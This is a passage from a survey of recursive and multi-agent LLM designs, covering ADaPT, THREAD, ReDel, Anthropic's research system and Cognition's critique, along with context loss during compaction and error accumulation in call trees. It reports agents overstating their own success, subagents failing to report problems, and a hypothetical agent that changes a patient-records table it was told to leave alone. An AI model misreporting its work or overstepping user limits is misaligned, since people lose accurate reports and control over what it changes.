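ReWOO is a planner–executor design, in which one model call writes a plan and other parts of the program carry it out. The planner writes every step before any tool runs, using labels such as #E1 to stand for the results. Workers run the tools and replace each label with the actual result. A solver then reads the plan and all the evidence and writes the answer. The planner never receives the results, so it cannot revise the plan.

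On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, ReWOO used about a fifth as many tokens as ReAct and was slightly more accurate (42.4% against 40.8%). To find out why planning without seeing tool results did not lower accuracy, Xu and colleagues read 100 failed runs of each design. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. After a poor search result, ReAct often looped between two tools, and 18 of its failed runs overflowed the context window, compared with none of ReWOO's.

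One ReWOO plan also relied on a Wikipedia article to give a person's age, which it might not include. In 11 of the 100 failures, the solver drew the wrong conclusion from a good plan and good evidence, compared with three for ReAct. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model did better without tools than with either design, scoring 80.6% when it answered directly, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct.

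Xu and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed plan is impractical when the planner knows little about its surroundings. In their example, an agent must find a vase in a room with a dozen shelves and several drawers and cabinets. A ReAct agent can stop looking as soon as it finds the vase, whereas ReWOO's planner must list every place the vase might be.

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMCompiler, which turns the plan into a graph of the dependencies between steps. For example, to work out how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's, the planner writes two searches and a calculation that uses both results. The searches run at the same time, and the calculation starts when both have finished. Ordinary code schedules the steps, so the program needs no further model call to decide what to run next.

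The graph mostly saved time and money. On 113 questions with dependencies of this kind, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 16.7 seconds with LLMCompiler and 35.9 with ReAct, and LLMCompiler cost less than a quarter as much. Accuracy was almost the same, at 89.4% with LLMCompiler and 89.1% with ReAct. With the weaker LLaMA-2 model, LLMCompiler was also about nine points more accurate, partly because ReAct repeated the same tool calls in about a fifth of the examples.

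LLMCompiler can also revise its plan. After the steps in a graph finish, the program can send the results back to the planner, which writes a new graph. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. In each round, model calls proposed and rated partial solutions, and if none had reached 24, the planner started another round from the best ones. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler solved about as many games as an existing search method and took roughly a third of the time.

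### ADaPT: splitting after a failure

A planner often cannot tell in advance which steps will be hard. A mug might be on the first surface an agent checks or at the back of the last cabinet. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, therefore waited for an attempt to fail before splitting the task. ADaPT, short for "as-needed decomposition and planning", has an executor that runs a ReAct loop, a planner that writes short plans, and an ordinary program that calls them both:

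```
ADaPT(task, level):
    if level > limit:
        return False
    done = executor(task)
    if not done:
        parts, logic = planner(task)
        results = [ADaPT(part, level + 1) for part in parts]
        done = logic(results)
    return done
```

The original task is at level 1, so a depth limit of three allows two layers of subtasks below it. The executor itself reports whether it has completed the task. The planner usually writes three to five steps and joins them with AND if all must succeed, or with OR if one is enough. The program runs the steps in order and stops an OR plan at the first success.

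One example comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The agent must put a clean mug on a desk. If the mug is in a cabinet, the run might go as follows:

- Put a clean mug on the desk (executor fails, planner writes an AND plan)
  - Find and take a mug (executor fails, planner writes an OR plan)
    - Take a mug from the countertop (fails)
    - Take a mug from the cabinet (succeeds)
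    - Take a mug from the drawer (not needed)
  - Clean the mug in the sink (succeeds)
  - Put the clean mug on the desk (succeeds)

The planner splits the search for the mug into steps but leaves the cleaning whole, because the executor can do that in one attempt. The call that cleans the mug receives only the last successful action, with no other record of the search, so it is prompted through examples to check what it is carrying before it starts. An agent in a simulated house can recover some missing context by looking around, which a worker in HCH who receives only a question cannot do.

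Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on 134 household tasks, 100 requests in a simulated online shop called WebShop, and 200 crafting tasks in TextCraft, a text game they built from Minecraft recipes. They compared it with ReAct, repeated attempts with ReAct, a fixed plan, and Reflexion, which writes notes on a failed attempt and then restarts the whole task.

| Method | Household tasks (%) | Shopping (%) | Crafting (%) |
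|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Fixed plan | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| Repeated ReAct | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

The fixed plan helped only on the crafting task, and on the shopping task it did much worse than no separate plan. ADaPT used about as many model calls as repeated ReAct and Reflexion, so extra attempts alone don't explain its lead over them. A single run of ReAct and the fixed plan often used fewer calls, so the comparison with them is less even.

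ADaPT also split harder tasks more deeply. Some TextCraft recipes need ingredients that the agent must craft first, sometimes from other crafted ingredients. ADaPT's successful runs reached an average depth of 1.9 levels on recipes with two layers and 2.8 on recipes with three. ADaPT succeeded on 78.2% of the two-layer recipes, compared with 26.9% for ReAct. On the three-layer recipes, ADaPT succeeded 38.7% of the time and ReAct 1.8%. However, TextCraft favours this approach because every recipe already lists the parts of the task.

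It is easy to split a task incorrectly, even with a recipe. One example in the planner's prompt is a plan for getting six dark oak planks. The plan calls for fetching one log and then making two batches of four planks, but each batch uses a log, so the plan is one log short. A fixed plan would stall at the second batch unless the executor worked out what was missing. With ADaPT, the planner can then split the failed step into fetching another log and making the planks.

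ADaPT works only if the executor correctly reports its failures. If it wrongly reports success, ADaPT does not split the task, and the level above counts that part as done. In the household and crafting games, the reported success rate was only slightly too high, since the agent either has an item or does not. In the shop, where a product can match some of a customer's requirements but not others, the reported rate was more than 30 percentage points too high.

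Later researchers trained models to judge their own work better. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to split tasks, solve the parts and evaluate the results. The model beat strong recursive agents by an average of 5.38 points on one set of text-based tasks and 13.14 on another.

Recursion can also waste computation on steps that are already simple. *LeafSkill* (2026) examined runs of ReCAP, a later recursive agent, in the game ALFWorld. It found that 44.5% of the main model's tokens went to turning fully specified steps into single commands.

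### Letting the model start its own children

THREAD (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) lets the model decide when to split a task as it works, whereas ADaPT leaves that decision to the surrounding program. The model writes out its work line by line, and when a line ends with a special marker, the program pauses the model and starts a child call to carry out that line. The child can take actions or start children of its own. When it finishes, the program adds its reply to the parent's text, and the parent continues.

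The parent can therefore revise its approach after every reply. For example, a parent that needs a clean bowl might start a child to find a bowl. The parent can then repeat the search if the child fails, or move on to washing the bowl if the child succeeds. ADaPT does not reconsider a plan this way. Schroeder and colleagues point out that earlier designs that adapt after a failure only add steps within the existing plan.

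Every call in THREAD starts with the same examples, but a child call receives only the last line of its parent's work. To fit more into that line, the parent can store information, such as a list of the features a shopper wants, under a short name. The program replaces the name with the full information when it starts the child. This resembles Ought's pointers, except that the child cannot choose whether to see the contents. Schroeder and colleagues warned that a child could still lack useful information, and that a parent might be unable to correct a child's mistake if the child reported it badly.

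They also ran ReAct and ADaPT on the same 134 household tasks with two models:

| Method | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 53.7 | 87.3 |
| ADaPT | 82.1 | 91.0 |
| THREAD | 95.5 | 98.5 |

ADaPT's lead over ReAct fell from 28.4 points with GPT-3.5 to 3.7 points, or only five tasks, with GPT-4. GPT-4 could already do most of these tasks in one loop, so the smaller lead does not mean that splitting stops helping as models improve. On the harder crafting tasks, Prasad and colleagues found that ADaPT helped GPT-4 more than it helped LLaMA-2, the weakest model they tried. The benefit seems to depend on how far a task is beyond what the model can do in a single attempt.

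THREAD's examples show the model when to start a child. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) replaces these examples with a delegation tool. The root agent writes instructions, and the tool starts a new agent to follow them. The new agent can do the work itself or delegate it again. A parent can wait for each reply, or start several agents and collect their results later.

With GPT-4o, ReDel did better than a single agent on most measures. On questions that require facts from many Wikipedia articles, a model judge accepted 49.4% of ReDel's answers and 39.4% of the single agent's. ReDel succeeded on 20.3% of tasks on simulated websites, compared with 16.2% for the single agent. It also wrote five fully acceptable travel plans out of 180, while the single agent wrote none. But ReDel met fewer of the travellers' specific requirements, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to a scoring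 program that rejected sensible entries such as "packed lunch".

The run logs showed two common mistakes in deciding when to delegate. An overcommitted agent does too much itself and fills its context window with search results. The original instructions may then drop out of the window, so the agent returns a summary of whatever is left. An undercommitted agent does no work and passes the task to a child, often because it wrongly assumes the child will have tools the parent lacks. The child may do the same, and so on until the chain reaches the depth limit or runs out of time.

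| Tasks | Model | Overcommitment (%) | Undercommitment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | GPT-3.5 | 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Wikipedia questions | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| Travel plans | GPT-3.5 | 96.7 | 0 |
| Travel plans | GPT-4o | 41.1 | 0.5 |
| Websites | GPT-3.5 | 54.6 | 17.7 |
| Websites | GPT-4o | 31.3 | 44.8 |

These rates are rough because Zhu and colleagues estimated them from the shape of each call tree. They counted every tree with one or two agents as overcommitment, even if the task was easy enough for one agent. Still, the stronger model delegated more, and on websites it often delegated without doing anything useful. ReDel already stopped agents from passing on their instructions word for word, but the chains still formed.

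Training later improved these decisions. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), agents trained to delegate outperformed single agents on all three benchmarks. After training only on medium-difficulty crafting tasks, the recursive agents solved 88% of the hard ones.

### Who decides the split, and who can revise it

In HCH, the same person chooses the split and can revise it. The designs of 2022 to 2024 divide these jobs in various ways.

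| Design | What decides the split | When the plan can change |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting | A model call, before any answers | Never |
| Decomposed prompting | A model call, following examples written by people | After each answer |
| ReWOO | A planner, before any results | Never |
| LLMCompiler | A planner, one graph at a time | Between graphs |
| ADaPT | A planner, after the executor reports failure | Only by splitting a failed part further |
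| THREAD | The model doing the task, guided by examples | After each child's reply |
| ReDel | The model doing the task | After it receives a child's reply |
| HCH | The person answering the question | After each answer |

ADaPT has HCH's recursive shape, but it uses a program to combine subtasks' reports of success or failure with AND and OR, while HCH has a person read each answer and think about it. If every part of an OR plan fails, the program reports that the plan has failed, and ADaPT does not call the model to check whether the plan was bad. ADaPT also tries each task before splitting it. This is reasonable when a failed attempt only wastes time, but if an agent buys the wrong product, a better plan cannot undo the purchase.

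THREAD is closer to weak HCH. Each call follows the same procedure, starts without its parent's full history and returns text that the parent can use to choose its next step. ReDel is similar but gives the model even more choice. Its chains of agents that pass work on without completing it show how much HCH relies on the person at each node. If every Hugh answers a question by asking the machine the same question, HCH never produces an answer. Ought's budget of calls would end the chain without answering the question.

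## Orchestrators with subagents and the dispute over lost context, 2025

In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told programmers not to build systems in which agents start other agents. A day later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained how it had built one and put it into a product. Their advice seemed opposed, but both companies had found that an agent often leaves something out when it has to put into words what a new agent needs to know.

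### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's Research feature answers questions that take a lot of searching. An orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, splits the question and hands the parts to subagents, each with its own context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a run in roughly these steps:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context window. If the context grows past 200,000 tokens, the scaffold cuts it short, and the plan could otherwise disappear.
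2. The lead agent writes instructions for each subagent. They should give an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
3. The subagents, usually three to five of them, search at the same time. After each search, a subagent judges the results and decides what to look for next.
4. Each subagent condenses what it has found and returns it to the lead agent.
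5. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it changes its plan or starts further subagents.
6. A separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents and matches claims to sources.

One of Anthropic's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The question is easy to divide among subagents because each can look up one company's board without knowing anything about the others. The research system found the answers, while a single agent running one search after another failed to find them.

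On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative improvement, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores. Multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many.

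Anthropic thinks the extra tokens explain most of the gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, differences in token use accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. The 90.2% gain therefore cannot settle the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka, because that would take a comparison with the same amount of computation on both sides. It does show that separate context windows are useful in practice, since several agents can read far more in total than would fit into one window.

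The early versions delegated badly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question, and some searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The lead agent also wrote instructions that were too short. When it wrote only a phrase such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the lead agent's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Like Ought's budgets, these rules limit the work spent on a question, but they take effect only if the model follows them.

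The lead agent also waited for a whole set of subagents to finish before it continued, so it could not correct a subagent's misunderstanding partway through, and the subagents could not communicate with each other. Anthropic advised against the design for work, including most coding, in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's results. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had seen little reason to run several prompts when one good prompt would usually do, but he wrote that Anthropic's account had overcome his scepticism.

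### Cognition's objection

Walden Yan, one of Cognition's founders, made the company's case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). His example is a hypothetical agent that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent gives one subagent the moving background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't look or move like the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine the two.

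Yan thought that sending both subagents the user's original request would rarely be enough, because in a real product the request is usually a long conversation. By the time the agent splits the task, it has also run tools and made decisions, and any of this might affect what each part of the task should look like. Yan's first principle was therefore to share the full record of an agent's work.

Two subagents that both know they are copying Flappy Bird can still draw the bird and the background in clashing styles, since neither sees what the other is doing. Yan's second principle was that actions carry implicit decisions. A programmer who draws a bird chooses its colours, size and outline thickness without recording those choices, so someone working at the same time cannot take them into account. Yan advised ruling out by default any design that breaks either principle.

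That leaves a single agent that works through the whole task in sequence. For tasks too long for one context window, Yan suggested a second model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained a small model to do this, and Yan admitted it was hard to get right.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Yan noted with approval that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used subagents at the time only to answer questions and never to write code in parallel. Anthropic's research subagents also only gather information. Their mistakes are easier to repair than those of subagents that write code, because a lead agent can compare conflicting search results or search again, but incompatible pieces of software may need rewriting.

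### What each design forgets

A single agent and a team of agents both lose information, but at different moments. Suppose a user asks for online booking on a clinic's website and says early in the conversation that dates are in day-month order and that the agent must not change the table of patient records.

A single agent reads the existing code and writes the booking form. After a few hours, its history nears the limit of the context window, so the scaffold performs compaction: it asks the model for a summary, discards the history and continues from the summary. The summary reads "Booking form finished and tested. Next, store the appointments and send reminders." It omits both conditions. Losing the date order does little harm, because the agent can reopen the form and see how it wrote the dates. But the rule about patient records had no other copy, so when the reminders need a phone number,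 the agent adds a column to the patient records table.

An orchestrator that delegates the work keeps a shorter history, so it still has both conditions. It asks one subagent to write the form and another to store the appointments, and it tells both to leave the patient records alone. It doesn't mention the date order, which seems obvious after the conversation with the user. The first subagent writes the day first and the second reads the month first. Each part passes its own tests, but when a patient chooses 3 April, the website books 4 March. The second subagent also finds that the clinic's old system rejects Sunday appointments, but it reports only that storage works, so the form keeps offering Sundays.

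| Information | Single agent after compaction | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Dates are in day-month order | Missing from the summary, but visible in the code | Known to the orchestrator, but not to the subagents |
| Do not change patient records | Lost | Passed on |
| The old system rejects Sundays | Kept if the agent found it after the last summary | Lost when the subagent finished |

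In both designs, a model has to predict what a later call will need, whether that call continues the model's own work from a summary or is a subagent working for an orchestrator.

### How much compaction loses

Models use long contexts less well than short ones, so a larger context window does not remove the problem. They tend to overlook material in the middle, and their performance falls as the input grows, even when the input contains everything relevant. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), reasoning gets worse well before the window is full. The same weakness affects compaction, since a model compressing 96,000 tokens tends to write a short and inconsistent summary.

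Compaction can have little effect on finished work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed across these settings. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on the paper task at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but only 0.38 at the lowest.

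The summaries were much worse at keeping rules. The program-building task prohibited copying the original program and using the internet, and required an original implementation. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. This result comes from only two programs, and another model judged which rules each summary had dropped. But Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in records of people working with coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

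They explain this by noting that an agent's progress is on disk, where it can reread its own files, while a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. Most benchmarks don't measure this kind of loss because they have one fixed goal and no user who adds conditions along the way. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a summary leaves out the condition a user had set and describes the job simply as deleting promotional and spam emails.

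An agent is also unlikely to notice such errors because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect them from the shortened context alone. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, but no model scored better. This may be because an agent with no sign that a rule is missing has no reason to look for it.

### What parents leave out

How much context a parent should pass to a subagent is a separate design choice. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three options on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Subagents that received only an instruction lacked clues from earlier steps. When subagents received the parent's whole history, the irrelevant material in it made their reasoning worse. Scores were highest when the orchestrator picked out the relevant parts of the history for each subagent.

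Passing the parent's full history to a subagent has another drawback, which counts against Yan's first principle. The history may contain a conclusion that the parent has since abandoned, and a subagent that starts without that history cannot be misled by it. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu (2026) found that some smaller models act on such an outdated conclusion even when the evidence they are given already contains the right answer.

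In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found many cases in which the orchestrator chose poorly what to pass on. They asked four models for short lists of facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator without web access had to send each item to a subagent, which ran on the same model, started with an empty context and returned only its answer.

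For facts from before the models' training ended, both set-ups were right 77% of the time. For newer facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the orchestrator 66%, even though the orchestrator's side had more searches in total, since each subagent had its own allowance.

Some of the errors began in the instructions. One orchestrator was asked about a new book called *The Calamity Club*. It did not recognize the title, guessed that it was a film, and told the subagent to find the year of the film. The subagent had no way to question the guess. Other errors arose when subagents returned their results. An orchestrator told a subagent to take growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent did not report this, so the orchestrator sent out more requests that failed in the same way. In another run, a subagent gave 2016 as the year of a novel,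 but the orchestrator overruled it because it recalled the year as 2022.

Stojanovska and colleagues told the subagents to report failed searches, but this helped only a little. Their tasks were also poorly suited to delegation. A list of five publication years fits easily into one context window, so splitting it brought all the risks of delegation and little of the extra capacity that Anthropic's system gained. The results are good evidence of the losses delegation causes, but weaker evidence of whether it helps overall on a question like the one about board members.

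### Counting the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) classified the failures of seven popular frameworks for running several agents together. Human experts read records of runs, named each kind of failure as they found it, and revised their definitions until independent readers largely agreed. This produced 14 kinds of failure in three groups. A language model then helped apply the list to more than 1,600 runs. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework.

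| Group | Share of failures | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Agents repeat finished steps, ignore part of the task or do not recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Agents drift off the task, do not ask about unclear instructions or act against their own reasoning |
| Verification | About 24% | Agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all |

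Two of the 14 kinds of failure directly concern lost context, and both are rare. Losing the conversation history made up 2.8% of the failures, and withholding information that another agent needed made up 0.85%. But failures caused by missing information often look like other kinds. For example, a reader of the clinic's records would probably mark the subagent that got the dates wrong as having ignored part of the task. The shares also don't isolate the effect of using several agents, since a single agent can stop too early, or repeat finished steps as BabyAGI did. Many of the frameworks differ considerably from an orchestrator with subagents, because they give agents roles such as programmer and tester and let them exchange messages.

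Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* whether stronger models make such teams unnecessary. They took three published comparisons in which several agents running on ChatGPT had beaten a single agent, and repeated them with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column gives the share of the single agent's errors that the team avoided, calculated from their scores.

| Task | ChatGPT, one agent and several (%) | Gemini, one agent and several (%) | Errors avoided, ChatGPT and Gemini (%) |
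|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions (HumanEval) | 67.0 and 87.7 | 90.2 and 93.2 | 63 and 31 |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 52.2 and 68.2 | 79.6 and 80.8 | 33 and 6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77 and 85 | 93.8 and 94.6 | 35 and 13 |

(Gao and colleagues give the first ChatGPT gain as 10.7 points, although the two scores are 20.7 apart. The gain shrinks on either figure.)

Part of the shrinkage is unavoidable, because an agent that already scores 94% leaves little room for improvement. But the team also avoided a smaller share of the remaining errors. Gao and colleagues found that the two designs both succeeded or both failed in about 80% of cases. They concluded that the hardest part of a task usually decides the outcome, and that working in a team does not enable a model to do a part it cannot do alone.

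AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was an exception. The single agent solved 25.0% of the problems and the team solved 38.3%, though the team read about 220 times as many tokens. This fits the pattern in the ADaPT results, where splitting helped most on tasks somewhat beyond what the model could do in one attempt. Gao and colleagues applied this pattern in a system that tries a single agent first and uses the team only if the answer fails a check. On one set of data-science problems, this system reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with about 62% for either the single agent or the team alone.

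The AIME team was a debate, in which several solvers worked on the same problem and another agent summarised their answers between rounds. These summaries could lose information. In one case a solver reached the right answer, 55, but the summary reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the same solver changed its answer to 28. None of the study's tasks was too large for one context window, so its results don't address Anthropic's main reason for using subagents. They apply to teams that reason through a problem together, whose advantage seems to shrink as models improve.

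### Cognition's partial revision

In September 2025, Yan still argued against splitting coding work among agents, comparing it to a game of telephone, according to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). By April 2026, Cognition was running several kinds of multi-agent system itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still objected to agents writing code in parallel, but reported good results when one agent does all the writing and others supply advice or criticism.

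A reviewer that checks Devin's code finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it starts without any of the coding agent's context, although Yan's first principle would suggest the opposite. Yan gives two reasons. A reviewer that has not seen the user's instructions is freer to question them, for example when the user has asked for something insecure. It also starts with a short context, while the coding agent may have been filling its own for hours. The coding agent still has to sort through the reviewer's findings, because only it has seen the user's instructions.

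Devin can now also act as a manager that divides a large job among other Devins. Getting this to work took more effort than Cognition expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and acted as if their subagents could see everything they could. Subagents that discovered something important did not pass it on to the others. Yan wrote that Cognition was still working on all of these problems, and described the remaining ones as problems of communication.

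### Isolation on purpose

Weak HCH isolates its workers from each other as thoroughly as any of these systems, so Yan's first principle would rule it out. Ought chose this isolation for oversight, whereas companies isolate subagents mainly to save space in the main agent's context. In *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic describes the main benefit as keeping the material a subagent reads out of the main conversation, and advises against subagents when each step depends on the full results of the previous one.

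The isolation may do less damage in HCH than in current products, because Hugh knows that he is writing to someone who has only the question, and he can consider what he would need to be told if he came to it fresh. Cognition's managers wrote instructions as if their subagents already had the same information. In HCH, a copy that gets an unclear question can also reply that the answer depends on, for example, the order of the dates, and Hugh can ask again with that detail. Yan recommends much the same when a weaker model consults a stronger one. If the answer depends on a file that the weaker model never opened, the stronger model should tell it to read the file and come back, though by default the stronger model tends to make up a theory.

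Anthropic also moved some way towards strong HCH, with its shared memory, by suggesting that subagents save long results, such as code or reports, as files and send the lead agent only a reference. This is similar to Ought's pointers. The lead agent does not have to restate work it has not done, but the method does not help with facts that no agent saved.

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), a sceptical LessWrong post about AI progress, argued that increasingly contrived scaffolds had brought almost no improvement. In the discussion, one participant argued that teams of agents did not work, and would not, because problems are hard to split well, which was Wentworth's objection to HCH. Another thought this too harsh on bureaucracies, whose successes rarely make the news. A third replied that working bureaucracies contain people who ignore a bad division of labour and do what is useful, and that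 HCH has no such people.

Anthropic's results, published three months later, count against the claim that scaffolds achieve almost nothing, but are more consistent with the argument about splitting. Subagents duplicated each other's work on semiconductors because the task was badly divided, and Anthropic's engineers fixed this by writing down how a lead agent should divide a task. The system then did well on questions whose parts are easy to find, such as a question about a list of companies.

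In the same discussion, one participant made the worry more precise by separating tasks that a capable newcomer could take over at any point after a quick look at the notes from tasks that depend on many interlocking details specific to one project. They expected language models to manage the first kind and struggle with the second. Someone replied that even the first kind requires a worker to know at each step which details to keep, which is itself hard. Compaction is this kind of handover, and it puts an agent in the position of a player in Ought's relay who starts from someone else's notes. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the stronger models handled such handovers well, except that they lost rules.

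## How errors accumulate in chains and trees of model calls, 2025–2026

A call can go wrong even when it has all the information it needs, and a large tree contains many calls. The simplest estimate assumes that each call is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single wrong call spoils the result. A chain of n calls then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If each call is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 calls succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 69 calls succeeds about half the time. If each call is right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 693 calls succeeds about half the time, so a small gain in each call's reliability makes much longer tasks possible.

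Even a shallow tree can contain many calls. If each call starts five others, a tree with three layers below the root has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 calls. If every call must succeed, and each does so independently 99% of the time, the whole tree succeeds about 21% of the time.

One remedy is to make each call three times and take the majority answer. If q = 1 − p is the chance that one vote is wrong, the majority is wrong with probability of at most

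3q²(1 − q) + q³

When q is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, and the tree succeeds about 95% of the time with three times as many model calls. But suppose half the errors are shared, so that all three voters give the same wrong answer on 0.5% of questions. Voting still removes almost all of the other errors, but the shared ones alone limit the tree's success rate to 0.995¹⁵⁶, or about 46%, however many voters the designer adds.

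| Set-up, with calls that are right 99% of the time | Chance that all 156 results are right |
|---|---|
| One call for each node | 21% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 95% |
| Majority of three, half the errors shared | At most 46% |
| One call for each node, and a check that repairs half the errors | 46% |
| One call for each node, and a check that repairs nine errors in ten | 86% |

Real systems depart from the assumptions behind these figures in several ways:

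- Calls are not equally reliable. Some steps are harder than others, and the same step can be harder within a longer task.
- One wrong call does not always spoil the result. An agent may see a test fail and fix its code, or a parent may ignore a bad reply.
- Errors are not independent. A wrong result can mislead the calls that receive it, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.
- Voting needs answers that a program can compare. Two numbers either match or don't, but two reports on the same subject never match word for word.

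Proofs of what recursion can achieve, such as the theorem in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), assume that every call does its part correctly, so they do not address how errors accumulate.

### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for every minute of human work. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out, each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with half-life h would complete a task of length t with probability

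S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the same formula, pⁿ, with n counting minutes of human work instead of calls. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He did not claim that the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

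Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and have grown very quickly since. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

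A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, gave horizons for 80% success that were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, they would be only about three times shorter.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which can be written as

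S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. The table applies both versions to a 27-hour horizon. It is only an illustration, because Hamilton's estimates come from earlier models and tasks.

| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
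|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The last row matters most for call trees, because each call in a tree has to be very reliable, but it is also the least certain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long.

The curve does not show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, because the average failure rate can also fall as runs on harder tasks drop out. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure at every step and the other half carry a 10% chance. The average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on hard tasks have failed and 87% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average rate is down to 2.2%, although the rate for each task has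 not changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, whereas they would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. This makes voting between whole attempts less useful, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

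Zhao used the repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within them, and found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task proceeds, and some evidence that they rise for several of the leading models. This interpretation holds only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, which Zhao then tested.

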